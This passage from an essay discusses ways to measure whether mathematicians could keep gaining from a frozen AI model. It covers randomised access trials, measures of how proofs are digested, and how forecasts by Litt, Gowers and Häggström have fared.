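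A newer model might also help write the scaffold, and its contribution would then count as a gain from better use of the old model. Testers could prevent this by letting only people and the old model build the scaffold.

### Following a fixed list between releases

Another test is whether progress continues between model releases. The Erdős problems provided a rough version of this test when progress on them plateaued in early 2026 and recovered around the release of GPT-5.5. In a better version, organisers would register several hundred open problems in advance, log every attempt, including the failures, and track the success rate in the months between releases. A rate that held steady or rose as users learned would be evidence that a fixed model is enough, while one that fell towards zero after each release and recovered only with the next would be evidence against it.

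Counting solved problems can be misleading when the number of attempts changes. Suppose users make 600 attempts in the first month and solve 12 problems, then make 150 attempts in the fourth month and solve six. The number of solutions halves, but the success rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

The periods between model releases probably understate how much users could get out of a fixed model. Someone who expects a better model in three months has little reason to spend a year building tools for the current one, but that work would make sense during a freeze. Tests of old models have the same weakness, because few people build scaffolds for a model that already has a successor.

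### Comparing people who have older and newer models

Some mathematicians use older or open-weight models because of cost, privacy or their university's rules. Dekoninck and colleagues place the best open-weight model about four to six months behind the leading ones. Researchers could follow these mathematicians and others who use the leading models, and compare how much each group's output of understood results changes, much as Hill and Stein compared proteins with and without earlier structures.

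If users of older models gained three-quarters as much as users of the newest ones, most of the benefit would come from having any good model. If only users of the newest models gained, freezing AI capability would probably prevent much future progress in mathematics.

The groups using older and newer models would differ in other ways, since a university that can pay for the newest models can usually pay for more staff and students. A theorem proved with the newest model also helps readers who use older models, which would make the older models look better than they are.

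Models a few months apart can also differ greatly in reliability. One MathArena test gives models false statements to prove. None of the open-weight models scored above 66.7%, which a model would get by always declining. Users of these models therefore have to do more checking.

First Proof's February batch was an accidental comparison of this kind, though it couldn't show how much of the companies' lead came from better models. Howlett reports that OpenAI's and Google's systems each solved several problems that the other couldn't. Mathematicians could therefore gain from using several existing models together during a freeze.

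### Randomised trials of access

Randomly choosing who gets a model would remove the differences between groups. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that Google built and gave to a few mathematicians. Some made discoveries with it, and others found it less useful. If Google had randomly chosen half of the interested mathematicians to wait six months, it could have measured how much the system helped.

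Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, ran a small randomised trial. Seven participants each tried to formalise six written proofs in Lean, three in a week when they could use any AI tools and three in a week when they could use none. The order of the weeks was random. Access to AI raised the probability of a correct formalisation by 30 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 50), or about six more successes in 21 attempts. AI had no clear effect on time. The estimate was seven minutes longer per problem, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer.

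The trial shows that such experiments are feasible, but it provides little evidence about freezing AI at today's level. The tools dated from summer 2025, and the participants already had the proofs, so they didn't have to discover anything. There were only seven participants, so one or two unusual ones could change the result. The person who relied most on AI had limited experience and formalised only one of the six problems correctly.

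A larger trial might have trouble finding volunteers willing to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with programmers. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a second trial, begun that August, returning participants took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because between 30 and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part at all.

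A trial of a freeze in AI capability could avoid much of this by giving everyone AI. Organisers would randomly assign mathematicians to an older or a newer model, and give half of each group a month of training from skilled users. Everyone would work on the same problems. Referees who didn't know the groups would judge the proofs, and the organisers would record how long each person worked, including time spent checking.

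If trained users of the older model did as well as untrained users of the newer one, training would have made up for a generation of AI progress. If training hardly helped but the newer model helped everyone, the case for a fixed model would be weak. The main confound would be people secretly using the newer model, which organisers could prevent by having everyone work on supervised computers.

The trial would need about 90 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 30% to 50%, and more if each person made several attempts. METR suggests short, intensive sessions and higher pay to get people to follow the rules.

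### Measuring digestion

A trial can show that people produce more correct proofs, but whether the AI meets the threshold for understanding depends on what other mathematicians later do with those proofs. Some signs that mathematicians have understood a proof appear within months, and others take a decade.

| Sign of digestion | When it could appear | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside the team gives a talk and answers experts' questions | Within months | Famous results attract speakers whatever their value |
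| Other people simplify the proof | One or two years | A shorter proof can be harder to read |
| People use its ideas to prove something else | About five years | A paper may cite the theorem without using the proof |
| Textbooks teach the result | Ten years or more | Few results of any kind get this far |

Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result, even one that a proof assistant has verified, unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it. A field could turn this into a measure by taking a random sample of new results each year and inviting someone to speak on each.

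Litt suggested to Epoch AI that one could measure a proof's effect on later work by waiting five years and counting the new results that use its ideas. Citation counts are a poor substitute because, as he notes, many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making progress towards it. Somebody would have to read a sample of the later papers to see whether they use the proof's method.

These measures should also be compared with the same measures for results that people proved without AI, since other mathematicians never use most of those either. Suppose mathematicians in a field used to prove 1,000 results a year, and people later used 300 of them. AI then adds another 1,000 results a year, of which people use 120. If people still use 300 of the human results, the total rises by 40%, to 420. But if mathematicians spend so much time reading AI's proofs that they use only 200 of the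 human results, the total is 320, a rise of less than 7%. Counting only the AI results would miss this loss, because that count is 120 in both cases.

Researchers could start such a study now. The 372 problems in OpenAI's October release are a ready-made sample from a single model, and each could be paired with a human result from the same field and year. The five-year count would be due in October 2031.

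### Forecasts and how they have fared

Most forecasts about AI and mathematics assume that models will keep improving. In March 2025, Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, giving odds of 3 to 1, that AI would not be able to write top-level papers by March 2030. At those odds, Litt breaks even if AI has a 25% chance of success. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. The papers must be in number theory and, in Litt's judgment, as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI must work without detailed guidance and spend at most $100,000 on computing per paper.

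In April 2026 a prediction market put the chance that AI would succeed at 63%, and Litt now expects to lose. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that in July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Neither this result nor the Riemann proof settles the bet, because the Jacobian conjecture isn't in number theory and Alpöge guided Claude through the Riemann proof. Litt also told Epoch AI that the ability had to be repeatable.

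AI could meet some of these terms even during a freeze. If computing costs fall at the slower of Roodman and Bye's two rates, a proof that costs $3 million in computing in December 2026 would cost less than $100,000 by early 2029, a year before the deadline. Lower costs alone could help Besiroglu win, as long as the model needed no guidance.

Litt's other forecasts were too cautious. He told Epoch AI that he expected at most one of the remaining million-dollar problems to be solved within ten years, and none by AI working alone. Two were solved between September and November 2026, though AI didn't produce the Riemann proof alone. In Epoch AI's earlier interviews, Tao thought that in about five years he might explain a proof to an AI system that would help formalise it as he wrote. Models could formalise long proofs less than two years later. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people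 at research in about ten years, and most of that time has yet to pass.

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (May 2026), Timothy Gowers describes giving the model open questions about how widely a set of whole numbers must be spread for its sums to take a required number of values. In under two hours, and with no mathematical help from him, it greatly improved a bound by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT. Gowers judged the result worthy of a chapter in a doctoral thesis. He guessed that mathematical research would have "changed out of all recognition" by 2029, the earliest that doctoral students starting in autumn 2026 would finish.

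It is too early to judge that forecast, and Gowers based it partly on how fast models were improving. But one change he describes doesn't depend on better models. Supervisors used to start students on an easy open problem, and AI can now solve many of those. A beginner now has to find a problem that AI can't solve alone, though the student may use AI to solve it. The minimum difficulty of such a problem keeps rising as models improve. If AI capability were frozen, that minimum would rise much more slowly, and supervisors would have time to learn which problems still suit a beginner.

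Two mathematicians have forecast what would happen if AI progress stopped, and they disagree. Litt told Epoch AI that if progress stalled at the time of the interview, he would expect productivity to grow about as it had before. He expected that computers would help people search through more examples and that the shortage of referees would get worse. He rated the models of that time at roughly the level of olympiad problems, so his forecast may not apply to the models of December 2026.

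In May 2026, Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology guessed in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that within six to 12 months any doctoral student in mathematics would be able to produce an acceptable thesis in a week. He thought this might happen even if models never improved again, perhaps as soon as experts such as Gowers and Tao published good guides to prompting. In March 2023 he had suggested that AI might write a passable thesis within a couple of years. Two years later it hadn't, though he says he was describing the early end of what he thought possible.

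Gowers's experiment gives Häggström some support, but the model built on a framework that Rajagopal had already developed, and a thesis usually needs more than one such result. Anyone who still has access to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro could test the forecast without waiting for a freeze. They could give doctoral students the model, a good guide to prompting and one week to write a thesis, then ask examiners to judge the theses and question the students.
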